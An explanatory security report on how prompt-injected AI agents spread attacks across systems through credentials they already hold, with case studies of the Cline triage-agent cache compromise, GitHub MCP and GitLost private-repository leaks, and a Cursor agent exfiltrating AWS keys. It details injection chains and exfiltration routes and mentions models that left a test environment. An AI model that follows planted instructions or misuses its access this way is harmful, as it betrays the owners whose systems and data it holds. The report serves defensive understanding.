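# Lateral movement through AI agents with privileged access: how far one injection can spread, and what limits it

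## What is lateral movement, and how can an AI agent become the means of it?

Lateral movement is the part of a computer intrusion in which an attacker goes from the first system they influence to others that it can reach. The first system is rarely the one the attacker wants. Someone who takes over a receptionist's laptop is usually after the payroll database, and between the two are several machines and accounts that each require a credential, such as a key, token or password, to prove identity. How far the attacker gets depends largely on which credentials they find along the way.

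An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. Organisations often give one agent credentials for several systems, and outsiders can sometimes steer it through prompt injection, which is text planted in something the agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. An agent manipulated this way keeps its legitimate access, so an attacker can move from system to system through it without logging in to any of them. An injection's reach, which security writers often call its blast radius, is the set of systems and actions it could affect if it succeeds.

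### The agent loop and the credentials in it

Suppose a company that runs an online shop sets up an operations agent to deal with faults. The agent consists of a language model and a program that wraps it. The program sends the model a task, such as a support ticket about a slow checkout page, and a list of tools for opening a session on a server, looking up the state of a cloud machine, or proposing a change to the shop's code. The model outputs the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the earlier text, and sends it all back to the model to generate the next step. The loop ends when the model outputs that the task is finished. Some products pause for a person's approval at certain steps, but agents are appealing because most steps don't need it.

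To do this work the agent needs credentials, and in this example it has three. An SSH key lets it log in to the company's servers through Secure Shell, the standard way to run commands on a remote machine. A cloud role is a named set of permissions in the company's cloud account, and a program running under the role can use any of them, for example to read stored files or restart machines. A repository token lets it read and change the source code that the company keeps on a service such as GitHub. All three belong to a service account, which is an identity for a program rather than a person.

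Normally, the agent reads the ticket, logs in to the web server, finds slow database queries in the logs, checks the database's load through the cloud role, and proposes a corrected query in the repository. It crosses three systems in a few minutes, as its owner intended. The model can do this without seeing any of the credentials, because the surrounding program can attach them to each call. Hiding a key from the model therefore prevents the model from leaking it, but anyone who steers the model can still use the key.

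Many such credentials are long-lived. According to The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026), the security vendor Token Security found that 51% of agentic chatbots' external actions relied on hard-coded credentials, which developers write directly into a program or its settings, rather than OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access. It also found that 65% of those agents had not been used since they were created. A vendor's survey is weak evidence about organisations in general, but an unused agent that keeps its credentials clearly has standing access, meaning access that remains in place whether or not a task needs it.

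### Moving with stolen credentials, and moving through an agent

In a conventional intrusion, the attacker searches the first machine for a saved password, a key file or a live login session, uses it to enter a second machine, and searches again there. Sometimes the attacker exploits a software flaw or a loosely guarded network path instead of using a credential. Each step takes effort and leaves signs, such as an account logging in from a machine where it has never appeared.

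In *AI agents as attack pivots*, the security consultant Schneider (2026) sorts the familiar methods into two groups, movement across the network and movement with stolen identities, and argues that agents add a third. In the shop's case, an outside attacker plants instructions in a support ticket. If the agent follows them, the attacker's influence spreads from the ticket to the web server, then to the files in the cloud account, and then to the source code. The attacker does this without obtaining any credentials, because the agent already had them for all three systems.

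Schneider distinguishes this attack from ordinary credential abuse, even though both use valid credentials, because the attacker never touches the credentials and instead manipulates the component that decides how to use them. The target server receives a call with a valid key in either case, but the manipulated agent is harder for defenders to detect. A stolen key is often used from an unusual place or at an unusual hour, while a manipulated agent calls from its usual machine, under its usual identity, through its usual tools. The logs record the call, but nothing in them distinguishes it from the hundreds of similar calls the agent made that week unless somebody has recorded which piece of text prompted it.

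A manipulated agent can use its access on the attacker's behalf, or it can hand over a credential that the attacker then uses in the conventional way. An attack can also combine the two. In February 2026, a researcher demonstrated an attack chain against the Cline coding assistant that began with an agent that read public issues and ended with a stolen release credential. The distinction matters for defence because shortening a credential's life limits what a thief can do with it, but does much less to stop an agent from misusing it while it is valid.

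An attack can also spread beyond what the agent can access directly. A change to the shop's source code goes to the build pipeline, the automated jobs that test, package and publish software, and those jobs run with their own credentials.

### Indirect injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect injection as the case where the user is the victim and the attacker plants the text in a web page, document, email or other source that the application will fetch. One planted text can affect everyone whose application retrieves it. Indirect injection is the form that matters for lateral movement, because an operations agent constantly processes text that other people wrote. The demonstrations that Schneider collects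 include injections in places that hardly look like messages, such as a descriptive tag on a cloud machine and the comment field of a customer's order.

The weakness comes from the agent's loop, which gives the model the owner's instructions, the ticket and the output of every tool as one stretch of text. Language models cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. SQL injection is a similar problem, in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command, but engineers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the data separately. Brodt and colleagues argue that the comparison misleads people because it suggests that a good enough filter will solve the problem. They also argue that it understates the damage, since SQL injection mostly stays within a database while a manipulated agent can do whatever its permissions and tools allow.

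The attacker also doesn't always have to overcome the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Brodt and colleagues note that when the planted instruction calls for something the model would do anyway, getting the model to read it may be enough. Reading a configuration file, restarting a service and changing a line of code are all routine in operations work, and whether any of them does harm depends on who wanted it and why.

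Norm Hardy named this situation in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*, long before language models. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, on a commercial time-sharing system. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. That directory held the company's billing file too. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in the directory. The user had no such permission, but nothing in the request showed that the compiler was writing the user's output rather than its own statistics.

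A confused deputy is a program with legitimate access that somebody tricks into using it for them. The trick works because of ambient authority, which is access that applies automatically to anything a program names because of the identity it runs under. The compiler only had to name a file in the directory for its permission to apply. Likewise, the shop's agent only has to name a server, and the surrounding program attaches the SSH key. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference to one resource combined with the right to use it in stated ways. The user would pass the compiler a capability instead of just a name.

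An agent is harder to secure than the compiler. The compiler's user supplied a single file name, which a programmer could in principle have checked against the user's own permissions. The author of a support ticket supplies free text that may influence every later tool call, and the agent usually has no record of what that author is allowed to do.

Two other situations can look similar to the victim but call for different defences. Attackers can run their own AI agents as hacking tools, but these agents start with no legitimate access to the target and have to gain it as a human intruder would. A model can also go outside its intended limits without any injected text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that several OpenAI models had left an isolated test environment and reached the production systems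 of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. A manipulated agent differs from both because an outsider directs it to use access that its owner granted.

### How often models follow injected text

If models never followed planted text, their access would matter much less. Developers have made progress on this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists resistance to injection in coding, computer use and browsing as the largest gain in its agent-safety tests. The table gives published rates for Opus 5 and its predecessor Opus 4.8 (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*) and the older Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat).

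| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% of attacks succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 5.5% succeeded |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | Indirect injection, reported by OpenAI | 97.13% robust |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Constrained coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% succeeded |
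| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extended thinking, 1 attempt | 17.8% succeeded without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% succeeded without safeguards, 57.1% with them |

Later Claude models have held or improved on this level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports results at least as good as Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

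The rows are not a ranking, because each percentage depends on the attacks in the test, the setting and the number of tries. Opus 4.6, for example, had no failures in a constrained coding environment but failed most of the time in a graphical interface. A zero in one setting is good news for people who deploy the model in that setting, but the shop's operations agent, which handles tickets, server logs and cloud tools, does not closely resemble any of the tested settings.

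Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. If every attempt on the graphical interface had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, twenty attempts would have produced at least one success about 98% of the time (1 − 0.822²⁰). The observed figure after two hundred attempts was 78.6%. Evidently, the attack succeeded early in some test cases and failed every time in others. A low average success rate can therefore hide a few situations in which the agent fails reliably, and an attacker who can file public tickets for free can keep looking for them.

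Taken at face value, OpenAI's 97.13% leaves roughly one failure in 35. A filter with that failure rate is useful, but it is inadequate as the only barrier between a public web form and a company's servers. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor's benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has an interest in that finding.

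The expected damage from injection is roughly the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by how much a successful attack can reach. Training has lowered that chance but doesn't change the reach, which depends on the agent's credentials. The agent's owner can restrict those credentials no matter which model the agent uses.

### How often injection has led to lateral movement

The best-known count comes from Brodt and colleagues, who took 36 documented studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and marked which of seven attack stages each one contained, from the first injection to the final harm. Lateral movement appeared in none of the 3 cases from 2023, 3 of the 12 from 2024, and 8 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Those 21 are all the cases they list for that period, not just the 15 that went through four or more stages.

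The share rises from zero to a quarter to 38%, but this does not establish a trend in real attacks. The study describes its cases as prominent and gives no rule for how the team selected them, and prominent cases tend to be ambitious. All eight recent cases with lateral movement are demonstrations by researchers or security companies. They show that lateral movement is possible in products people use, but not how often criminals attempt it.

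Brodt and colleagues also define lateral movement broadly, as any spread from the first point of compromise to further agents, users, applications or systems, including spread within one device. In three of the eight cases, the agent used broad permissions it already had. In one of these, a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to operate other applications and household devices. In another two of the eight, planted text copied itself, through messages in one case and code repositories in the other. The remaining three went through a software project's supply chain, a pipeline that began with a work ticket, and a browser assistant with access to several accounts. Only some of the eight resemble the case of the shop's agent with its SSH key and cloud role.

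Other reports also suggest that the weakness is well proven but that the actual harm recorded so far is modest. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, again put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language-model applications. Brodt and colleagues sorted the published countermeasures by attack stage and found that most of the effort went into the early stages, either keeping injected text out or making models refuse it. Only three kinds of countermeasure were aimed at lateral movement: detecting text that copies itself, isolating sensitive data from the model, and restricting an agent at each step to the tools that step requires.

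## How did text in a GitHub issue reach private code and release credentials?

GitHub stores source code in repositories, which owners can make public or private. On most public repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue, a post that reports a fault or asks for a feature. Busy projects get more issues than their maintainers can read, so some use an AI agent to sort them and write a first reply. That agent has to read text from strangers, and it often runs inside the project's build pipeline.

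Researchers have shown two ways text in a GitHub issue can reach private code or release credentials. At the coding-tool company Cline, an agent with little access ran alongside a release job with much more. In two demonstrations on GitHub's own products, a single connection gave the agent access to both public and private repositories, and the agent copied text from a private repository into public view.

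### The triage agent at Cline

Cline makes an open-source coding assistant that developers add to an editor such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code) or run from the command line. Khan (2026), the security researcher who found the flaw, disclosed it in *Clinejection*, and Cline published its own *Post-mortem* (2026). These are the two detailed accounts of the case, and they agree on nearly everything.

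On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a job to GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. Whenever any GitHub user opened an issue, the job started Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to read the issue, look through the code and respond. The job put the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions, and the agent could run any shell command on the temporary machine GitHub provided for the job. Cline later wrote that such a setup is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

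The maintainers had been more careful with the agent's repository token, which let it read the code and write to issues but not change the code. The only secret directly exposed in the job was the API key for Anthropic's model. Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, notes that the job had no access to the release secrets, which limited what an injection could do there. Someone who reviewed only the job's permissions would have expected vandalised issues and perhaps a stolen model key.

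### The shared build cache

A build cache stores files, such as a project's outside packages, so that jobs don't have to download or rebuild them each time. On GitHub Actions, jobs that run on a repository's default branch, its main line of code, share a cache. A job can read and write to it even if the job's author never set up caching. Cline's triage job ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the job that published nightly builds, which are early versions for testers. The nightly job loaded its packages from that cache. Someone in control of the triage machine could therefore change those packages and run their own code in the nightly job, which held the publishing tokens.

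This made the cache an undeclared path between the two jobs. Narrowing the triage token's permissions did not close it, because the job's access to the cache came from where it ran, not from a permission the maintainers had granted. The path was dangerous because the job that handled text from strangers could write to the cache, and the job that held the most valuable credentials trusted its contents.

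Khan found that the production release job, which publishes the versions most people use, loaded nothing from the cache. Production releases were still exposed because the nightly publishing tokens also worked for them. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two catalogues of editor extensions, tie a publishing token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions as the same publisher. On npm, the main JavaScript package registry, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and production releases.

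Cline told Khan that production releases had needed a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure. But the approval was a step in Cline's own pipeline, and anyone with a publishing token can publish to the registry without using that pipeline.

| Starting point | Access available there | Where it led | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public issue | An agent that any GitHub user could start and that could run commands | The triage job's temporary machine | Khan reproduced this in a copy of the repository |
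| Triage job | A build cache shared with the nightly job | The nightly release job | Cline confirms the path; Khan found signs of tampering |
| Nightly release job | Publishing tokens for three registries | Power to publish production versions | Cline confirms that the tokens were exposed |
| npm token | Publishing rights for the command-line program | Machines that installed version 2.3.0 | Happened on 17 February 2026 |
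| VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX tokens | Publishing rights for the editor extension | Editors that update automatically | Possible; Cline found no unauthorised version |

Khan's test covered only the first row. He copied the repository, changed little except the logging, and used his own Anthropic account. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, carried out the planted instruction in every attempt. He worked out the later steps from Cline's public job files and from earlier cases where he had used the same method against build caches. In its post-mortem, Cline accepts the whole chain as a real weakness, so the limits of Khan's test leave little doubt that the attack was possible, but more doubt about whether anyone carried it out this way.

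### Thirty-nine days without an answer, and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting form and by email to Cline's security address. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the security address again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. The flaw had been open for 50 days by then, 39 of them after Khan's first report.

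The maintainers also began to rotate the publishing credentials, issuing new ones and cancelling the old. This worked for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, but on npm they deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked an npm page that lists an organisation's tokens, but it showed none active because it did not include the exposed one.

The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked, and Khan passed this on. Cline answered on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token, and that an audit of its releases up to 9 February had found nothing unauthorised. The audit finding proved correct, but a clean release history could not show whether a stolen token still worked.

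At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the right token, so the unauthorised version was current for about eight hours. According to the company's comparison of the files, the intruder had changed only the version number and one installation step, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine.

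Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* adds that Cline's maintainers had already set up a trusted publishing process, which ties each release to the project's own automation. The intruder appears to have bypassed it with the long-lived token. A safer publishing process gives little protection while an older credential can still publish releases.

### Did the real attacker start with an issue?

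Khan saw signs that somebody had tampered with Cline's cache before he published anything. Several nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of a tool he had released for research. He wrote that the triage agent was the most obvious way in, but that it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. He said only that whoever published the package on 17 February had "presumably" exploited the same problem.

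Other accounts omit this caution. Snyk, which sells software-security tools, states as fact in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw. Cline's post-mortem explains how the flaw exposed the token and says that a third party used it, but does not identify any malicious GitHub issue that started the intrusion.

The theft and use of the token are therefore established, but the role of prompt injection is a well-supported inference. Khan's explanation fits the timing, the marks in the logs and the credential that the intruder used, but the only confirmed injections are the ones Khan ran against his own copy. The recent cases of lateral movement that Brodt and colleagues counted were all demonstrations. Cline is a strong candidate for the first well-documented criminal or mischievous case, but the injection that would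 have started it has not been confirmed.

### Low impact, critical exposure

Cline judged that "the actual user impact here was low", because the added program was harmless, the window was short and the editor extensions were unaffected. The GitHub advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), also rates the severity as low. Endor Labs reached the same view despite what it calls a high download count. Cline's post-mortem doesn't give the number of affected users. Intelligibberish's *Clinejection* (2026) gives a figure of 4,000 developer machines in its title, but this secondary account is weak support for the figure.

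In contrast, Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026) rates the same release as critical and marks it as attacked. Before the release, Khan had warned that a hostile party with the production tokens could mount a "devastating supply-chain attack". Cline had recently celebrated five million installs. An editor extension runs with all of its user's permissions, which on a developer's machine often include access to SSH keys, other credentials and private source code. A malicious update could have started a new round of lateral movement from each machine that installed it.

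Khan's assessment is more useful than the low ratings for estimating reach, because it describes what the intruder could have done rather than what the intruder did. Nothing Cline did made the package harmless, and the same token could have delivered something much worse. Cline's claim that nothing else happened is fairly well supported, since the company compared the npm packages with their source code file by file and traced every extension release to an authorised job. Cline was auditing itself, but it described its method in enough detail for others to repeat much of the work on public releases.

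### What Cline changed

Cline removed its AI triage jobs and said that any future automation of this kind would have read-only access and no shell. It stopped using the cache in every job that handles publishing credentials. For npm, it replaced long-lived tokens with short-lived proof of which job is publishing. Staff who rotate a credential must now test the credential itself or match its fingerprint, rather than rely on a management page for confirmation. The company was also setting up a process with deadlines for handling vulnerability reports.

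Removing the triage agent blocked only one way in. The cache change stopped anyone who gets control of a minor job, whether through an AI agent or an ordinary software flaw, from using it to reach the tokens, so it would have been worth making even if Cline had never used AI. Khan had also advised Cline to publish nightly builds under a separate name, with credentials that had no access to production. The post-mortem does not list that among the changes, though it says the company was still reviewing all its automation credentials.

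In its March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that Actions secrets are hard to use safely because they apply to a whole repository or organisation, and promised controls that bind a credential to a specific setting in which a job runs. Such controls would help where a secret is available to jobs that don't need it. They would not by themselves have protected Cline, because the nightly job was supposed to have the publishing tokens and the intruder's code only had to run inside that job.

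### One account for public and private repositories

The second route is shorter and needs no stolen credential. It goes through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a language model to outside tools. The server lets an agent read issues and code and open pull requests, which are proposed changes that a repository's owner can accept or reject. Anyone can read the pull requests on a public repository.

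*GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), by Invariant Labs, a company that sold agent-security tools, describes a user who has one public repository and several private ones. The user connects the desktop version of Claude to GitHub through the GitHub MCP server. An attacker then opens an issue containing an injection on the public repository. When the user later asks the agent to look at the open issues, it reads the planted text, opens the private repositories, and writes what it finds there into a pull request on the public one.

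Invariant Labs ran this attack with Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, on test repositories it had created. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the user's salary, and their plan to move to South America.

The attacker had no right to read any of this, but the user did. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server gave the agent the private data because the agent was using the user's account. The agent was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, and its ambient authority was the user's GitHub account.

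Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, says the case combined private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. A single GitHub connection supplied all three. It gave the agent access to both public issues and private repositories, though a user might think of it as one tool for one service.

The one check in this attack was that Claude Desktop, by default, asks the user to confirm each tool call. An attentive user could have refused the call that opened a private repository. Invariant Labs says, plausibly but without giving figures, that many users choose to allow calls permanently and stop watching them.

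The company stressed that the server's code had no bug and that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone. It recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product could enforce. An agent that had read the public issue could then not open a private repository in the same session. The rule would also block legitimate work that spans repositories, such as changing a shared library and then the programs that depend on it.

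In August, GitHub (2025) announced a partial defence in which the server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as tokens and block them. The feature is free on every plan and closes a common way for an injection to extract credentials, the kind of leak most likely to help an attacker reach another system. Because it only looks for credentials, it would not have blocked the private data in the Invariant Labs demonstration, such as a salary and a plan to move abroad.

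### GitLost

A year later, researchers showed much the same leak in an agent that ran with no user present. GitHub Agentic Workflows, introduced in 2026, lets a team describe an automated job in plain English for an agent to run on GitHub Actions, using Claude or GitHub's Copilot. On 6 July, the security company Noma published an attack on Agentic Workflows called GitLost.

*GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes a workflow that started when an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and text, could reply in a comment, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, public and private. Noma's researchers opened a public issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched an introductory file from one public and one private repository and posted the contents of both in a public comment. Levi adds that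 other triggers also worked.

mcp.directory's *GitLost* (2026) points out that the component that leaked the data was an MCP server. GitHub had already built defences against this kind of attack. Four months earlier, its *Under the hood* (2026) had warned that an injected agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments, and had described how each agent runs in an isolated container behind a firewall. A separate stage handles the agent's writes to GitHub, so the agent never has write permission.

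These measures did little against GitLost because the attack used each part of the workflow for its approved purpose. The agent had permission to read the private repository, and its job included posting comments. The data left through GitHub, so the firewall didn't stop it. The only remaining defense was the model's refusal. The model refused at first, but Noma tried variations until a small change of wording worked.

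Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) treats it as a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that failed. GitHub's documentation supports the second reading. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says an agentic workflow cannot read other repositories by default. The owner has to add a personal access token, a credential that carries a user's access to chosen repositories, and configure the workflow to use it. Levi writes that an attacker only had to open an issue at an organisation that uses these workflows and wait, but this applies only to organisations that had set up that access.

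The demonstration also took place on Noma's own repositories, as Expert Insights notes, so it cannot show how many organisations had chosen such settings. Two months after the disclosure, *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reported no confirmed exploitation.

An owner might still choose a broad token because a useful reply to an issue may depend on code in another repository, and one token takes less effort than a separate one for every job. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, who argued that the boundary around a private repository had held only while everyone reading the code was a human employee. An employee who received the same request in a public issue would probably have wondered why a sales executive was asking there.

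### How GitHub responded to GitLost

Noma reported its findings to GitHub before publishing. It believed code could not fix the problem, so it proposed only a documentation note about sharing tokens between repositories. In the first days after the disclosure, The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that GitHub had neither added the note nor answered questions from The Register. Kiteworks (2026), in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, says that GitHub later updated its documentation and that Noma considers the design flaw still present. Kiteworks sells access controls, and its account is second-hand.

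According to a report by Forkast, GitHub advises limiting an agent's token to a single repository, restricting what public-facing workflows can write, and restricting whose text the agent reads. Limiting the token would have stopped GitLost, since the agent couldn't have leaked a private repository it had no access to. It would not have helped Cline, whose agent already had a token that was limited to one repository and couldn't change the code.

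GitHub had also been reducing the need for such tokens. On 11 June, it announced in *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) that workflows could run without one. According to the documentation, workflows still need a token to read other repositories, which is the access GitLost used.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a feature that restricts whose text an agent reads. The system ranks each issue, comment or piece of code by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has approved it. Text that a maintainer has merged into the main code ranks highest, and text from an unknown account with no history ranks near the bottom. The owner sets a minimum rank, and the agent never receives anything below it.

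A strict setting would have hidden Noma's issue from the agent if it came from a stranger. That setting suits a triage agent poorly, because much of its work is reading reports from strangers. GitHub Next suggests that such agents exclude only anonymous newcomers and still read reports from regular contributors. They would then miss some genuine first reports, and an attacker could still reach them by building up a modest history of contributions or taking over a trusted account.

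The feature belongs to a larger design that could address the leak itself. In this design, known as information flow control, every item also carries secrecy labels that record where it came from. When an agent reads from a private repository, its own set of labels S(agent) must include that repository's label. It may then write to a destination only if

S(agent) ⊆ S(destination),

so that the destination is cleared for everything the agent may have read. In GitLost, S(agent) would have contained the private repository's label and S(destination), for a public issue, would have been empty. The rule would have blocked the comment however the attacker had phrased the request, because it does not depend on the model's judgement.

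GitHub does not enforce this rule yet. GitHub Next says its system tracks the flow of private data but does not control it, and that "integrity filtering cannot prevent leaks across repos". An owner who gives one agent access to both private code and public comments therefore relies on the filter, the model's refusal and the choice of token.

### Other agents in build pipelines

Cline's setup was not unusual. Before Khan published, the security company Aikido had described the same pattern, which it called PromptPwnd. Text from outsiders enters the instructions of an agent that has tools or secrets the outsiders lack. Aikido reported that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies and Google's repository for its command-line agent, Gemini CLI. Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws and did not name the five companies in its summary, but Google fixed its repository within four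 days, which is some confirmation that the problem was real.

In a set of findings called Comment and Control, a researcher named Guan reported injection flaws affecting coding agents from three of the main suppliers: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot (VibeCodeHQ, 2026). Google resolved its flaw between October and November 2025, and Anthropic paid a reward in November. GitHub first dismissed the report it received in February 2026, then reopened it and paid a reward in March. A reward doesn't show that every customer is safe. None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier that security scanners use to find known flaws, so a team running an old version would have had no automatic warning.

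In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported a further weakness in Claude Code's GitHub Action, which Cline had used. An attacker who influenced the agent might be able to steer its file-reading tool towards sensitive files on the machine running the job. Cline's plan to limit future agents to reading would take away the shell, and with it the easiest way to alter a cache, but an agent that can only read files may still find a credential. It could then pass the credential on through any means of writing, such as a reply to the issue.

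Attackers are meanwhile probing the same pipelines without any AI involved. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) reports that the security company Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments on 61 public repositories, most of them posted within 43 minutes on 1 September. Radware found evidence that the commands hidden in these posts ran in two cases, and could not tell whether any code had changed. The commands could run only where a job pasted the text of a post directly into shell code, a mistake that a maintainer can find by reading the job's file. An agent with a shell makes the same kind of attack possible even in a job without that mistake, because the model can turn the text of an issue into a command by itself.

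## How does a manipulated agent get from one machine into cloud accounts?

Cline's triage agent ran on a temporary machine that GitHub provided for each job. A developer's laptop, by contrast, collects credentials over years of use, and a coding agent on it can usually open any file the developer can.

An attacker can reach a cloud account without a network path from the laptop, because cloud providers let customers manage their accounts over the public internet, through an interface that accepts requests from anywhere with a valid credential. The provider checks which identity the credential belongs to and what that identity may do. Customers can add conditions, such as requiring requests to come from the office network, but a basic access key works from any computer.

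On laptops, the credential is often a long-lived key saved in a file. A machine running in the cloud may instead have an identity attached by the provider, and a local service issues short-lived tokens for that identity to programs that request them. An agent on such a machine can have access to a cloud account even though nobody gave it a key.

### A job test with hidden instructions

*The Take-Home Test* (2026), by Mitiga, which sells cloud-security monitoring, describes how an attacker used a coding agent to steal a saved key. A developer received a private invitation to a repository disguised as a take-home test for a job. It looked like an ordinary web application, with documentation, and contained no malware. The attacker had hidden instructions in files that coding agents read for guidance about a project. The repository's settings also connected the agent to a tool on a server the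 attacker ran. The attacker described the tool as a check of the developer's setup that needed cloud credentials, among other things.

The developer opened the repository in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. An auto-run setting let the agent use the terminal and outside tools without asking for approval. The developer then asked the agent how to run the project locally. The table lists what the agent did after that question, with Mitiga's timestamps.

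| Seconds after the question | What the agent did | What this produced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the repository's guidance files and tool settings | The hidden instructions |
| 29 | Read the saved credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS) | A long-term access key |
| 42 | Asked AWS whose key it was | The account and identity |
| 58 | Read the settings for Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of machines | The groups the developer could connect to |
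| 69 | Read the records of Terraform, which sets up cloud infrastructure | An outline of that infrastructure |
| 90 | Searched files for more secrets | Several further secrets |
| 111 | Called the attacker's tool | The collected data left the laptop |

The agent had the access key within half a minute and sent it away 82 seconds later, too fast for any security team to respond. The developer also had little reason to step in, because the injection suppressed the agent's usual commentary on its actions. Without auto-run, Cursor would have asked for approval, and a request to read cloud credentials might have looked odd after a question about starting a web application. That could have helped only if the developer still read such requests, and Invariant Labs suspected that many users don't.

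The laptop's security software raised no alert because developers routinely read settings files, query AWS and search code. Mitiga concludes that controls on the laptop don't stop this kind of attack, but one incident is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

AWS's logs may have been a better place to look. At 42 seconds, they showed a call made from a developer's laptop with a build pipeline's key. If the pipeline normally ran elsewhere, a rule that flags use of its key on an unfamiliar machine could have caught the call. Mitiga, which sells monitoring for unusual behaviour by identities, recommends this kind of monitoring. An alert would have come too late to prevent the theft, but somebody could have revoked the key before the attacker did much with it.

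### What the attacker could do with the key

The stolen key belonged to a service account for the build pipeline, and Mitiga considers this the lasting harm. The attacker needed the agent for less than two minutes. After that, the attacker had an ordinary stolen credential, which would work until someone revoked it in the cloud account, even if the developer wiped the laptop, uninstalled Cursor or deleted the repository.

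According to Mitiga, the account behind the key had access to stored files, databases, secrets, finished builds and internal repositories. The observed timeline ends when the data leaves the laptop, and Mitiga does not report that anyone then used the key. It lists the later steps as possibilities. If the account could change permissions, the attacker could have created more keys and users. With suitable permissions, the attacker could also have altered the build pipeline and put a back door into the company's software.

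Mitiga's summary says that the exercise escalated into "persistent, off-host access to production cloud infrastructure". The attacker gained the means for such access, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the attacker entered the infrastructure and stayed there.

Revoking the stolen key is enough if the attacker never used it. But if the attacker used it to create other accounts, those accounts still work after the key is revoked, so the company has to search its whole cloud account for additions it didn't make. It also has to check whatever the pipeline has built since the theft.

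Mitiga doesn't name a victim or explain how it obtained a record accurate to the second. It says the case resembles Contagious Interview, a family of fake-recruitment campaigns known since at least 2023, but doesn't attribute it to anyone. If Mitiga's account is accurate, it is better evidence than the Cline case in one respect, because the injection appears in the observed timeline rather than being inferred. But it is much harder to check, because Mitiga is the only source and has a product to sell. In the Cline case, several outside companies, the researcher who found the flaw, and Cline itself all published accounts of the same events.

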